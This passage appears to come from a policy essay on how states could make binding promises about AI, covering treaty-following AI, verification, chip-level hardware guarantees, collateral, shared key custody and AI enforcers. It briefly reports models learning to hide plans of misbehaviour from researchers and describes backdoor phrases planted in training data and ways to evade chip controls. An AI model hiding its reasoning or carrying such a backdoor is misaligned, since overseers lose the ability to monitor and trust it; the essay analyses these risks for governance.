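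The idea adapts an earlier proposal by the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe and others for AI that follows the law in general. Part of O'Keefe's case concerns promises that people make before advanced AI exists and must keep afterwards. Two AI companies might agree to share profits and take the same safety precautions, so that neither has to race. Years later, one of them runs an AI agent whose only goal is to enrich its shareholders. The agent could earn money through a separate business and pay the shareholders directly, leaving the company with little to share. It might also find ways to corrupt the court that hears the other company's complaint. A company that foresees this has little reason to sign. It might sign if both companies promised to use only law-following agents, told those agents to treat the contract as binding on them, and let a neutral inspector verify that they had done so.

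Restraints built into AI agents help states less than they help companies. They address the risk that an agent will break a promise its owner meant to keep, or break one on the owner's behalf without orders, but the owner can still retrain the agent. If a company's directors changed their minds and did this, the other company could sue. If state B gave up military AI in return for state A's promise of protection, B would have no court that could stop A's ministers from retraining A's agents.

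Nothing in the AI's reasoning procedure prevents A from retraining it, and experiments on open-weight models suggest that an owner can remove trained restraints cheaply. *Treaty-Following AI* argues that a state is responsible for what its AI does partly because the state will, or should, be able to halt it at a moment's notice. That seems right both as law and as a safety measure, but it also means that A can stop payments to B by halting the AI that makes them.

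Maas and Olasunkanmi treat verification as an open problem, but they suggest ways to check that a state's agents "are—and remain—deployed" as agreed. These include comparing the weights in use with an approved version and making every agent connect to a certified server that randomly audits its legal judgments. Inspectors could also measure a data centre's energy use, which might reveal long computations missing from the AI's written reasoning. That reasoning is not reliable evidence by itself, because in some experiments researchers penalised models for openly planning to misbehave, and the models learned to hide such plans.

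New versions of the AI are a further difficulty. The treaty could require A's AI to ensure that all its successors follow the treaty too, but the AI might then need wide access to A's networks and authority over A's research. Maas and Olasunkanmi doubt that most governments would grant this, and point out that granting it would be dangerous if the AI itself had gone wrong. They also mention locking certified models against any change, which raises the question of who would hold the key.

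*Treaty-Following AI* lists withdrawal clauses among the ordinary parts of a treaty, but leaves open when and how a treaty for AI agents should allow withdrawal. Its closing discussion covers verification, teams of agents and the effects on international law, but does not address what happens to a state's AI when the state withdraws, or who would then retrain it.

How far the AI can bind A depends on whether the AI's limits end when A lawfully leaves the treaty. If they do, A's ministers can lift them just by sending B a letter of withdrawal, and the AI will have followed the treaty to the end. If the AI keeps to the treaty after A has left, it holds A to more than the law requires, which gives A a strong motive and a respectable reason to retrain it.

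### Removing the means or the will to dominate

Patell and Guest consider a stronger measure they call a foreclosure guarantee, a step that a state takes now to make it extremely difficult or impossible for itself to threaten its rivals' survival later. In one version, A's AI would be unable to design decisive new weapons or launch devastating cyberattacks. In another, the AI would be able to do these things but would refuse, even if A's government ordered it to.

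If B were certain that such a guarantee would hold, it would have no reason to fear destruction, but it could still fear the harsher terms that a stronger A would demand in peacetime.

The experiments with filtered training data suggest that A would find a missing ability harder to restore than a missing willingness. But dangerous skills can emerge as a by-product of general ability, so A would have to suppress them in every new model. A would also weaken its own defences, because an AI that can't find flaws in B's software probably can't find them in A's.

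To change the AI's willingness, A could write respect for other states' sovereignty into its model specification, the developer's document setting out how a model should behave. Patell and Guest think this would send a signal even if officials could easily get around it. A could also add public procedures for changing the document, audits whenever anyone removed the guarantee, and tight limits on who may use a model without it. These measures would not stop a determined government, but more officials would have to break rules to make a change secretly, and making it openly would warn B.

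Under the restraint that Patell and Guest imagine, each model would refuse to help build a successor unless the successor had the same guarantee, including the same refusal. If the first model has the guarantee and every model passes it on, all later models will have it too, whatever A's ministers want by then.

The chain breaks if A's engineers can finish a successor without the current model, perhaps by using a copy of an older one saved before the chain began. The chain also depends on each model being able to tell whether its successor has the guarantee. B's engineers had the same task at the start, but a model inspecting its successor may be less capable than the AI it inspects, and A may be trying to mislead it. Building even the first model is a problem, because developers do not yet know how to make an AI refuse reliably.

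The chain would have to be very strong to reassure B. In the earlier illustration, B stayed at peace only if the yearly chance that the restraint failed was below about 2.8 percent. If A replaces its model four times a year, each handover has to succeed about 99.3 percent of the time, since

0.993<sup>4</sup> ≈ 0.972.

Nobody has a way to measure such a figure for models that don't exist yet.

### Chips that enforce the rules

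A restraint in the hardware might be harder to remove than one in the model. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each advanced AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a "guarantee processor", which all data entering or leaving the chip would pass through. This processor could produce signed statements about the chip's work, for example that a model's training used less than a certain amount of computing, without revealing the exact amount. It could also enforce rules, for instance by stopping a large training run that the states had not approved, or by letting a powerful model run only on approved chips with its safeguards switched on.

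In principle, this could add a restraint that treaty-following AI lacks. If A's chips could run only a certified version of the AI, A's engineers could no longer put a retrained version into service within a week. They would first have to change the rules in the guarantee processors, defeat the cases, or find chips without a guarantee processor.

The rules would be part of the firmware, the basic software inside the guarantee processor, so they would be controlled by whoever can approve new firmware, which could be the chip's owner or a group of states. If every change needed the signatures of both A and B, A could not loosen the rules alone. Petrie and colleagues argue that even the most powerful states would then find it hard to abandon the agreement by themselves, which would extend its guarantees into the future. This comes closer to addressing B's fear than examining A's AI could.

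Joint signatures would also give B power over A. The processors would stop the chips from working unless they received new firmware regularly, perhaps every three months. If B refused to sign a routine update, much of A's AI, including civilian systems, could shut down within three months. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider letting old firmware last longer when states disagree and having a baseline set of rules to fall back on. If the old rules stayed in force, B couldn't shut down A's chips by refusing to sign. But A could then refuse to tighten a rule, and a limit on computing has to tighten as algorithms improve.

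Breaking into a finished device should gain A little. If sensors detected an intrusion, the device would erase the secret key that it uses to sign its statements. It could also destroy the AI chip by blowing a large number of microscopic fuses. A might do better by tampering with devices in the factory. To catch this, Aarne and Petrie suggest thoroughly testing about one finished device in a thousand. If A slipped in 1,000 compromised devices, the chance that inspectors would pick at least one of them is

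1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup> ≈ 0.63.

For a single compromised device the chance is only 0.1 percent, and one may be enough to smuggle a powerful model out of the controlled chips. The proposal therefore adds other checks, such as cameras, inspectors who stay at the factory, and random distribution of devices so that A can't count on receiving the ones it altered.

B might also suspect that the designers had left themselves a backdoor. Aarne and Petrie cite long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. If A and B could not agree on one design, each could supply its own guarantee processor, and the device would lock whenever the two gave different outputs. A could then not loosen the rules by exploiting a flaw in its own processor. But either state might be able to disable the other's chips by making its own processor give a different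 output.

Chips without a guarantee processor are the largest gap. State A may already own many of them and could make more in secret. Aarne and Petrie propose that an international body register chip factories, relevant chips and large data centres, while intelligence agencies look for hidden stocks. Petrie and colleagues concede that a state able to make its own chips could gradually leave the agreement by making uncontrolled ones, so the agreement could not bind every member permanently.

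Even so, A would need much longer to leave. Suppose A needs three years to make enough uncontrolled chips to train a leading model, B notices after one year, and B needs six months to respond. B then has a year and a half to spare, whereas it had none when A only had to retrain a model. B would have less time to spare if A only wanted to run or adjust a model it had already smuggled out, because a modest number of uncontrolled chips might be enough.

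Military uses are the hardest to control. A guarantee processor inside a drone could confirm which limits on the drone's behaviour A had programmed, but A might replace the chip when war came. Petrie and colleagues call preventing this "a very difficult problem". A processor also can't detect how people will use a result, because an AI searching a program for flaws performs the same computation whether A means to repair them or exploit them.

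Petrie and colleagues report a simple model of when states would stay in such an agreement. The agreement would be stable if a state that broke away had at most a 75 percent chance of winning the race that followed, if racing carried at least a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, and if winning was worth less than about 1.5 times as much as the agreement. A rough calculation gives nearly the same threshold. Let the agreement be worth 1, and let defeat and catastrophe both be worth 0. Breaking away is then worth

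0.75 × 0.9 × 1.5 ≈ 1.01,

which is about the same as staying. In the running example, however, A gets 0.4 a year from the treaty and 0.9 if it can dominate B, which is 2.25 times as much. By the same calculation, A would stay only if its chance of winning was below about 49 percent. The chips would have to do more than expose a breach. They would also have to keep A from gaining much of a lead before B could react.

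The complete system does not exist. In April 2025 Petrie and colleagues were confident that engineers could build some version of it, but expected that high physical security and sophisticated verification could take several years. Some AI chips already offer "confidential computing", which encrypts data while the chip is working and lets the chip confirm certain facts about its own security. Early versions could build on this and use seals, sensors and cameras for physical protection. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) also considers adding hardware to existing equipment, or changing only the firmware or software. In February 2026 Patell and Guest still thought the technology might need several years. If B expected A to pull ahead before then, the prospect of such chips would not help B.

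### Weapons that fire only in defence

In 1987 the engineer Eric Drexler suggested that new technology might allow weapons with no use in attack, which he called active shields. A missile battery might stay locked until its own sensors detected incoming missiles, so that A's officers could not use it for a first strike even if ordered to. Patell and Guest mention the locks on nuclear weapons as a partial precedent. Those locks stop an officer from firing a weapon without the government's authorisation, but an active shield would have to restrain the government as well.

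B would need to be confident that A's weapons have such locks, that A can't remove them, and that A isn't building replacements without them. The locked weapons would also have to make up a large part of A's arsenal, or B would still fear the rest. Both states would also have to be unable to fool the sensors. A would have a reason to fake an attack by B to unlock its weapons, and B would have a reason to hide a real attack to keep them locked. Patell and Guest expect this to make negotiations difficult, because each state would argue for triggers that it privately knew how to fake.

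A lock based on location would be simpler. A missile could disable itself on entering B's airspace, so it would need to detect where it is but not who started the war. Patell and Guest think such a lock would be easier for states to agree on and harder to fool. It would not help much if the states disagreed about where the border ran, or if A wanted something outside B's territory.

How fast A could undo these restraints depends on whether they are in the software or the hardware. A's technicians might remove a software lock in a day. But if the weapon's basic design makes it useless for attack, A has to build new weapons, which B has a better chance of noticing.

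Weapons that fire only in defence can still shift power. A perfect missile shield would fire only at incoming missiles, but it would let A attack with its other weapons without facing retaliation. A might not even need to attack, because it could demand a larger share of the disputed good once B could no longer threaten it. The better the shield worked, the fewer other weapons B could safely let A keep.

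### The cost of a restraint that A cannot remove

If A's government can't remove a restraint, it also can't correct a mistake in it. Suppose the treaty forbids A's AI to disable satellites, and a third state then uses satellites to guide an attack on A. Or suppose a training error makes the AI treat ordinary air defence as a breach. A government that had kept control of its AI could fix either problem quickly. The successor chain would deliberately suppress the power to change an AI's goals, which, as Patell and Guest point out, many researchers consider essential for preventing accidents with powerful AI.

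The running example roughly shows how much risk A should accept. A treaty that both sides keep is worth 4 to A, and war is worth 3. If a serious mistake in a permanent restraint would leave A with nothing, A should prefer the restraint to war only if it thinks the chance of one is below 25 percent.

An emergency release would reduce this danger, but A could also use it to break the treaty. If B thought there was a 30 percent chance of that, it could be at most 70 percent confident that the restraint would last, which is less than the 78 percent or so it needed to stay at peace. A release that made the restraint safe enough for A might therefore leave B with too little confidence in it.

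States A and B could instead require that both approve any change, through jointly signed firmware or joint custody of the systems. They would then have good reason to fix mistakes that hurt them both. But if a mistake hurt only A, B might refuse to correct it or demand something in return.

A tribunal could sometimes settle such disputes. Maas and Olasunkanmi note that it could change its interpretation of the treaty over time, so the AI would not be tied forever to one text. They also warn that the tribunal might depart from the states' intentions and cause them to withdraw. If A's AI obeyed the tribunal's rulings on the use of force, the judges would also have some control over A's army.

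These tools could also make bad rules hard to change. Patell and Guest warn that a method for preserving respect for sovereignty in every future AI could preserve malicious principles just as well. Petrie and colleagues accept that a worldwide system for controlling computing would have "significant potential for abuse". Their main safeguard is that several major states must approve every rule, which should prevent any one of them from using the chips for its own political ends. This gives less protection to people whom all the governments would like to control. Rival governments might agree, for instance, to stop private citizens from running AI that helps them avoid surveillance. Chips that only report on their use would give governments no new power to coerce anyone, but they also wouldn't stop A from breaking a rule.

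One compromise would let A remove the restraint by itself, but only after a year's public notice. The chips could enforce the delay by accepting the new firmware only after the year was over. If B needed six months to respond, it could do so before A removed the restraint.

Whether the warning would help B depends on what the restraint had limited. If it had limited only A's behavior, A might have grown as strong as it would have without a treaty. B would then do no better by fighting than by accepting A's new terms, so the warning would not help. If the restraint had instead limited the computing behind A's military strength, A might be little stronger when it gave notice than when it signed. B could then use the year to rearm, or fight with nearly the same chance of winning as before.

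## Collateral, joint control and outside enforcement

A could also keep full control of its AI, without locks or notice periods, and hand over something valuable as collateral, which it would lose if it broke the treaty. A's ministers would then have a reason to keep their word whatever the AI was like, so B's engineers would not have to judge the AI's character.

### Assets that a state would forfeit

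Kings used to give their children as collateral for treaties. In 1526 Francis I of France, a prisoner of the emperor Charles V, signed a treaty giving up Burgundy and sent his two eldest sons to Spain as hostages in his place. Once free, he repudiated the treaty even though Charles held his sons. The boys spent about four years in captivity before he ransomed them.

The modern equivalent is escrow, in which a third party holds assets and returns them only if the owner keeps to the terms. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could deposit money, other property or computing power, which it would forfeit if it used AI to threaten a rival's survival. They count this among the more promising ways to penalize a state for breaking its word. Unlike a loss of reputation, the penalty would not depend on voters or foreign governments objecting to the breach.

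Collateral also changes what B has to watch, because the treaty can tie the penalty to how much of the disputed good A takes. B may not see A retrain a model, but it will notice if A starts taking 0.9 of the good each year instead of 0.4. Nobody would destroy large collateral because A took 0.42 one year, so the treaty would need smaller penalties for smaller breaches.

Someone has to decide when A gets its deposit back. If the treaty sets a date, A can wait, collect the deposit and break its promise the next day. That sounds fatal, but B might accept it anyway. In the running example B has to decide this year whether to fight, because its chances fall next year. Suppose the deposit holds A to the treaty for *N* years, during which B gets 0.6 a year, and A then takes 0.9 for ever. Peace is worth

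6 − 5 × 0.9<sup>*N*</sup>

to B. With ten years this comes to about 4.3, which is less than the 5 that B expects from war. With sixteen years it passes 5, and B stays at peace even if it expects the worst afterwards. Patell and Guest add that B could use the time to negotiate a better settlement or to catch up with AI of its own.

The deposit also has to be very large. Once A is stronger, breaking the treaty brings it an extra 0.5 a year, which is worth 5, or twelve and a half years of what A gets from the treaty. If A deposits a trillion dollars and AI then makes its economy ten times larger, losing the deposit hurts about as much as losing 100 billion would have hurt at the start. Patell and Guest suggest deposits that grow with the economy, or assets that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts. But the threat of losing artefacts probably would not deter a government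 that was close to dominance.

Finally, A might take the deposit back by force, using the same weapons it turns on B. The holder's best response is to destroy the assets as soon as it sees the attack begin, so A would have to strike B and the holder at the same time. If A had an independent 90 percent chance of success against each, it would succeed against both 81 percent of the time. With deposits in three countries, A would have four targets, and its chance of succeeding against all of them would fall to about 66 percent. A dominant state might have much better odds.

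### Chips in another country

AI chips, unlike most deposits, can remain useful to their owner while someone else holds them. A could house many of them in a country it does not control and use them remotely to train and run its models, as companies already do with rented computers. If A broke the treaty, the host could seize or destroy them. Patell and Guest think a state might leave chips abroad indefinitely on these terms, which would remove the problem of the return date. The deposit's value would also keep pace with the value of AI, as long as A kept a fixed share of its computing power abroad.

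Losing the chips would probably still be too small a fine to deter A. Suppose A's AI computing earns it 1 a year, as much as the whole disputed good is worth, and half of that computing is abroad. If A needs two years to replace the lost chips, it loses 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.95 by breaching, less than the 5 it stands to gain. But losing the chips also weakens A. Suppose that without them A can take only 0.6 a year, and that B uses the two years to restore the old balance. A then gains 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.38 from the breach, less than the 0.95 it loses, so it keeps its promise. Chips held abroad work as collateral mainly if losing them weakens A for long enough that B can recover.

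B would be a poor host for A's chips. The treaty is worth 6 to B and war is worth 5, so if B could start a war, keep the chips and gain more than 1 from using them, it would do better to attack. Good collateral is valuable to its owner but of little use to its holder, and a data centre, unlike a prince held hostage, is useful to whoever holds it. B's engineers might also try to steal A's weights from chips in their own country. A neutral host has less reason to seize the chips or steal the weights, but it must be willing to destroy a data centre that earns it money, perhaps while a newly dominant A is threatening it or offering it a bribe.

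A could also move its important work home shortly before a breach, leaving the host with idle machines. B might anticipate this if it could measure how heavily the chips abroad were being used, or if it spotted new data centres in A.

The United States would have to build a great deal abroad to offer such a deposit. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were on American soil in May 2025. Some commercial deals resemble an exchange of hostages. Under a May 2025 framework, the United Arab Emirates was to get a one-gigawatt computing cluster in Abu Dhabi, and Emirati money was to go into American facilities. NYU DRI's *The AI Race Beyond Chips* describes each commitment as depending on the other. But the UAE is an American partner, so China would have little reason to expect it to punish Washington on China's behalf.

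Collateral requires a dependency that is hard to reverse, which governments may also see as a danger. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) recommends that policymakers work out which assets can go to which countries before today's investments create dependencies that are difficult or impossible to reverse. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept a mechanism like this today, and far from obvious that it should. They also worry that once a state can bind itself, its rivals may press it into making promises that they have no reasonable claim to.

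### Switching off the violator's own systems

A machine could take the host's place, and A could not bribe or frighten it. Patell and Guest call this automatic degradation. Sensors would watch for a first strike by A and, if they detected one, trigger a mechanism that locks or destroys things A needs, such as its AI systems, weapons or financial networks. Their toy example is a switch that cuts the power to A's most important military data centres.

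However, A could disconnect the switch. Unlike chips held abroad, it would be in A's own buildings, where A's engineers might bypass it just before the attack. The designers could make it fire at any sign of tampering, but this would cause more accidents. A might also build new AI systems with no switch attached. Patell and Guest note that this would at least be expensive and suggest, more speculatively, that the switch could also fire if anyone detected A building them. B would then need to search A's territory for hidden models again.

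If the switch fired by mistake, A would lose much of its defence at once. B could also cause a false trigger deliberately by faking the signs of an attack by A, then strike when A's data centres shut down. The switch would then have given B a reason to attack first, when its purpose was to remove such reasons.

How easily B could fake an attack depends on the sensors. With weapons that fire only in defence, B would instead want to hide a real attack. Patell and Guest suggest that blocking a message is often easier than forging one with a valid digital signature, which favours this arrangement over defence-only weapons. With physical sensors such as radar, however, faking an attack may be easier than hiding one.

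Innocent errors also limit how severe the penalty can be. Suppose a false trigger would cost A 5, the amount needed to deter it, and has a chance *f* of happening each year until it has happened once. The expected cost to A, counted from today, is

5*f* / (0.1 + 0.9*f*).

The treaty is worth only 1 more to A than war. The expected loss from false triggers reaches 1 when *f* is about 2.4 percent, so if they were more likely than that, A would rather fight B than accept the switch. A lock lasting only a few months would do less harm if triggered by mistake, but it would also deter less. The two states could let a council halt the punishment, as the Security Council could have done with the sanctions on Iran, but a dominant A might then pressure the council.

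### Models that neither state controls alone

Collateral leaves A in sole control of its AI, but the two states could share control of a model by encrypting its weights and splitting the key. A sealed device would pick the key *k* and a random number *r*, then give *r* to A and *k* − *r* to B, with the numbers wrapping round like the hours on a clock. Adding the two numbers gives the key, but either one alone reveals nothing about it. As long as the weights stayed encrypted, neither state could run, copy or retrain the model without the other.

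Computers have to decrypt the model's weights to run it, and whoever controls those computers could copy the weights. A and B would therefore need something like the jointly overseen data centre that Harack proposed for inspections, or chips that follow only rules signed by both states.

Each state could still act alone in several ways. B could refuse to supply its half of the key, which would hurt whichever state relied on the model more. A could record the model's answers and train its own model to imitate them, a method called distillation. Both could keep building other models, because shared custody covers only the weights in the vault.

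If the states trained the model together, each could examine the data and code for hidden loyalties. That would help, but A's engineers might slip in a few examples that teach the model to obey a secret phrase, and B's engineers might not find them among billions of others. Both teams would also know how to build such a model again afterwards.

If A steals a copy of the model and B doesn't have one, A can use the model's full power as soon as it loads the weights onto its own chips, and can remove the restraints. A single shared copy therefore gives each state a reason to steal it before the other does.

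If both states hold full copies from the start, neither gains by leaving the arrangement with one. Each can also retrain its copy as it likes, so the arrangement doesn't restrain either state's AI. But it may make the shift in power much smaller. Suppose the model would raise A's chance of winning from 0.4 to 0.8 if A alone had it, but only to 0.45 if both did. B then has no reason to attack, even if it knows that A's copy is completely unrestrained. A would have to share each later model as well. Even then, if A had five times as many chips as B, it could run five times as many copies.

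### Guarantors in civil wars

A third party could also enforce the treaty. The best evidence comes from civil wars, where the fighters face an extreme version of B's problem. Walter (1997), in *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement*, asked why only 20 percent of civil wars between 1940 and 1990 ended in a negotiated settlement, compared with 55 percent of wars between states. Her answer is that states can keep their armies after making peace, while a government and its rebels have to merge into one country, so each must eventually disarm. A side that has disarmed can neither enforce the deal nor survive a breach of it.

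Walter examined 41 civil wars and counted a settlement as successful if it lasted at least five years. She defined a guarantee as any outside power's promise to protect the two sides while they carried out the treaty.

| | Settled | Fought to a victory |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiated, with a guarantee | 6 | 0 |
| Negotiated, without a guarantee | 2 | 9 |
| Did not negotiate | 0 | 24 |

The two exceptions, Colombia and Yemen, fit her theory fairly well, because the parties there had no organised armies to disband. The other explanations did worse, although a military stalemate did help. Wars over ethnic identity and wars over things the two sides could easily have divided were each about as likely to end in a settlement as other wars. Long and bloody wars were more likely to lead to talks, but their length and bloodshed didn't predict whether the talks would succeed.

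The guarantees varied greatly. Syria sent 30,000 soldiers to Lebanon in 1976. Britain stationed 1,200 Commonwealth troops in Zimbabwe, some at the camps where rebel fighters assembled. The rebel leader Robert Mugabe later called this "really vital". In Sudan, the guarantee was little more than the word of the Ethiopian emperor, Haile Selassie. Where the guarantee was weak, the treaty usually specified in detail how the sides would share power, so that each kept some strength of its own.

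Outside powers might have backed the settlements that were going to succeed anyway. Walter tested for this by looking only at the 17 wars with negotiations, and the link remained strong. Walter also read the history of the talks and found that the two sides kept asking who would protect them even after they had agreed on everything else. This makes a spurious link less likely but doesn't rule it out. Twenty years later Dwyer (2017), in *Window for Peace*, pointed out that there was still no systematic study of how such guarantees come about.

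Six cases is also a small sample. If guaranteed settlements succeeded only 70 percent of the time, all six would still succeed about 12 percent of the time. And five years is a short test. War returned to Sudan in 1983, eleven years after the settlement, and Lebanon's militias were fighting again long before 1990.

Later research has mostly questioned how forceful a guarantee has to be. *Liberal Social Reconstruction and the Resolution of Civil Wars in Central America* questions whether forceful guarantees are necessary. *Mediated War and Civil War* summarises Hartzell and Hoddie's finding that peace may last longer when the parties carry out agreements to share political, military, territorial and economic power. It also reports that peacekeeping after a war is associated with longer peace. In her later book, *Committing to Peace*, Walter extended the data to 1992 and gave power-sharing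 a place beside outside guarantees.

A and B would have difficulty finding a guarantor. Walter requires a guarantor to have its own interest in keeping the promise, enough force to punish whichever side breaks the treaty, and some way to show resolve, such as troops already in place. If A and B are the two strongest states in the world, nobody else has enough force. Walter thought that states could often manage without a guarantor, because a state with its army intact is no worse off after a surprise attack than it was before the treaty. But if A gained a decisive strategic advantage, B would lose that protection and be about as exposed as a disarmed rebel force, even with its army intact.

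### An AI as the guarantor

If no guarantor is strong enough, the two states might build one. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, suggests that states with conflicting values could design AI systems to pursue a compromise, then give those systems the military power to enforce it. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as any person. A later Forethought essay, *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, describes the same procedure for a constitution. People would first give the AI the goal of enforcing the constitution, then give it the means to do so.

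If the AI that both states have inspected holds the weapons itself, and neither state can access its weights, the inspectors' findings may stay true. This would remove the main weakness of inspection, which is that A can retrain its AI once B's engineers have left.

The plan assumes that some deal exists that both sides prefer to fighting. Given Fearon's arithmetic, this is its safest assumption, and it fails only if a state values its rival's losses for their own sake. Even two states that each want all of an indivisible prize could draw lots, with odds that reflect their strength. Powell objects that the loser of such a lottery could still go to war, but an armed enforcer would prevent that.

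Outside enforcement also needs an AI that reliably follows fixed rules, which nobody can build today. The enforcer would at least have no owner trying to retrain it, so its rules would only have to withstand accidents and outside attacks.

Both governments would have to be sure enough of the enforcer, and here there is a regress. To trust it, B must trust the tools that examined its weights, the computers that ran those tools, and the people or AI systems that built both. A sabotaged tool could approve a sabotaged enforcer. Optimists reply that the deal only has to be better than the alternative. Suppose a faulty enforcer would leave a state with nothing after this year. B then accepts the enforcer only if it is at least 81 or 82 percent confident that the enforcer is sound, since

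0.6 + 0.9 × 6*q* ≥ 5

only when *q* is at least 0.815. A, which expects less from war, needs about 72 percent. If B's confidence rests on three checks that it trusts 95 percent each, it has about 86 percent and accepts. With five such checks it has about 77 percent and attacks. So the regress does no harm if it soon reaches something simple enough for people to verify for themselves, such as a small circuit. Nobody has shown that it would.

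Leaders would also have to give up their weapons. Partial precedents include the American states, which handed military power to a federal government but still fought a civil war about seventy years later, and the members of the European Union, which have given up some of their sovereignty. Leaders may grow used to relying on AI as it takes over more of their armed forces, and those systems may advise them to accept the deal. Leaders would have reason to question whether that advice is neutral, since an AI would be recommending that they give power to an AI.

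The handover itself may be easier here than it was for the fighters Walter studied, who dreaded that moment. Suppose A has 60 units of military strength and B has 40, and each transfers the same fraction of its forces at every stage, so the ratio between them stays the same. Once they have transferred a sixth, the enforcer and B together are as strong as A, so the enforcer can protect B from then on. Once they have transferred half, the enforcer is as strong as both states together. Walter argued that even a gradual plan eventually leaves each side defenceless, but here the enforcer grows stronger as the armies shrink. This calculation assumes that strength is easy to count, that A has no hidden forces, and that the enforcer can use the first weapons it receives as well as their owners could.

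Timing may be the plan's weakest point. Until the enforcer holds real power, A and B can rely only on each other's promises, and all the dangers of a coming shift in power apply. In the running example, A's advantage arrives next year, but designing an enforcer, checking it and transferring weapons to it could take many years. Once A was dominant, it would have little reason to sign. Higher stakes would give both sides more reason to negotiate, but would also give B more reason to attack while it can. For the plan to work, AI would have to improve the means of reaching agreements faster than it shifted power, and there is no evidence yet that it will.

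### How long such an enforcer could last

Forethought argues that an institution run by AGI could last for millions of years if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and gave it the means to defend itself. Finnveden and his co-authors claim that this is feasible, but say little about how likely it is. They consider agreement between states a much larger obstacle than the cost.

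Preserving the rules would be the easy part. If the institution keeps three copies of every digit, each with an independent chance *e* of an error, and uses the majority value, the chance of getting a digit wrong is 3*e*² − 2*e*³. An error rate of one in a million falls to about three in a trillion, and more copies reduce it further. If the copies are on several continents, no local disaster could destroy them all.

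Applying the rules in the same way forever is harder. An AI has to learn about a changing world, and what it learns might alter its goals. The institution could keep an untouched copy of the original AI and start it afresh to judge each new dilemma. It could also reset its working systems often and have several of them vote on important decisions. Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that such methods could practically eliminate internal drift, but say they cannot identify every source of it. They also assume that people can first give an AI the intended goals, which they expect to be possible with enough time and effort.

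An enforcer for A and B alone would not have this kind of security, because a third state could build a stronger AI and defeat it. It would need either worldwide membership or the power to stop outsiders from catching up. An institution of this kind might assign an AI to watch each person to protect itself from every threat, though Finnveden and colleagues think much less would probably be enough. If it wanted to prevent changes to its values, it might even suppress new ideas in philosophy or ban better AI.

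The same methods would preserve a bad agreement equally well. If the AI systems served the rulers of A and B rather than their peoples, the rulers could divide the world between them, and nobody could ever overturn the result. Finnveden and colleagues suggest an institution that resists every change except those made through approved routes, such as a democratic vote. A and B would then have to agree on who votes. If a simple majority could rewrite the treaty, the state with fewer people or fewer allies would fear being outvoted, as B now fears A's army. Requiring both governments to consent would remove that fear but would again let either one block a repair the other needs.

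By the earlier calculation, an enforcer that held A to the treaty for sixteen years, rather than millions, would be enough to keep B from attacking, if B was certain it would last that long. A fixed term would make any mistake less permanent, though both states would have to be sure that the enforcer would give the weapons back. As the end of the term approached, the state that expected to be weaker afterwards would want an extension, and the other would have good reason to refuse.
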